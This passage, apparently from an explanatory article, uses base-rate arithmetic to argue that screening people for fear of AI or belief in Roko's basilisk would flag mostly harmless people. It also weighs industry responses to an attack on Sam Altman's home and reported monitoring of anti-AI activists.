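If the authorities treated the belief as a warning sign, they would flag all 100,000 believers. A good questionnaire might identify 90% of the dangerous people and wrongly flag only 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag nine dangerous people and about 5,000 harmless ones. No test is known to be this accurate for fear of AI.

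The authorities could then check who on this shorter list had named a target or begun to prepare an attack. If this check kept eight of the nine dangerous people and 1% of the harmless ones, about 58 people would remain.

| Screen | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief alone | 10 | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Questionnaire | 9 | about 5,000 | about 556 |
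| Questionnaire, then signs of preparation | 8 | about 50 | about 6 |

The last step helps most because it is based on what people have done. The police would still be sent to six harmless people for every dangerous one, and they would miss two of the 10 dangerous people. They would also need a way to learn about preparations without searching 5,000 homes.

Believers could be much more dangerous than average even if almost all of them are harmless. In the example, one in 10,000 believers attempts violence. If the rate among everyone else were one in 100,000, believers would be 10 times as likely to attempt violence, but 99.99% of them still would not.

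With the real numbers, screening people for fear of extinction would work even less well. A September 2026 poll found that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, which would be about 170 million adults. Even if 100 of them attacked someone because of this fear in a year, the rate would be about one in 1.7 million. Far fewer people accept the basilisk, but a survey of 75 apparent believers is too small to reveal a risk of one in 10,000, because at that rate the expected number of violent people among them would be less than 0.01.

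### Do warnings about believers help?

After the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". His concern has some merit, because a person who hears every day that a few named executives are about to kill everyone might conclude that violence is self-defence. Writers who believe in the danger can describe it without implying that violence is justified, and can say that attacking people is wrong. Warnings about violence also help potential targets protect themselves, and a relative who knows the signs might get help for someone before they act.

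But Lehane works for a company that benefits if criticism of AI seems dangerous. AI companies have also frightened the public. Fortune (2026), in an article about Lehane's remarks, attributed part of the backlash to industry leaders' predictions about jobs, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Altman was more careful than Lehane. He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but said criticism of AI came from sincere concern about very high stakes.

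Warnings about a belief can also turn ordinary critics into suspects. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September 2026 on one company's plans to monitor its opponents. A company that has had a violent threat in its lobby has good reason to look for others. But if it looks for people who oppose AI instead of people who threaten violence, it will collect information on many peaceful campaigners, for the reasons in the example above.

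The South Korean case involved an explicit threat, which is a much better reason to investigate than an opinion. Even so, police carried out a raid over an apparent joke. Whether the raid was worthwhile depends on how many such threats are serious, and nobody has published that figure.

No known attack has resulted from belief in Roko's basilisk, so a public warning that its believers are violent would protect almost nobody. It could easily hurt the larger number of people who are frightened by the idea and ashamed of their fear. When LessWrong banned the subject, some worried readers had to look for help from strangers on another site. Readers who expected to be treated as potential killers would have even more reason to keep quiet, and their friends would be less likely to notice if they became seriously ill.
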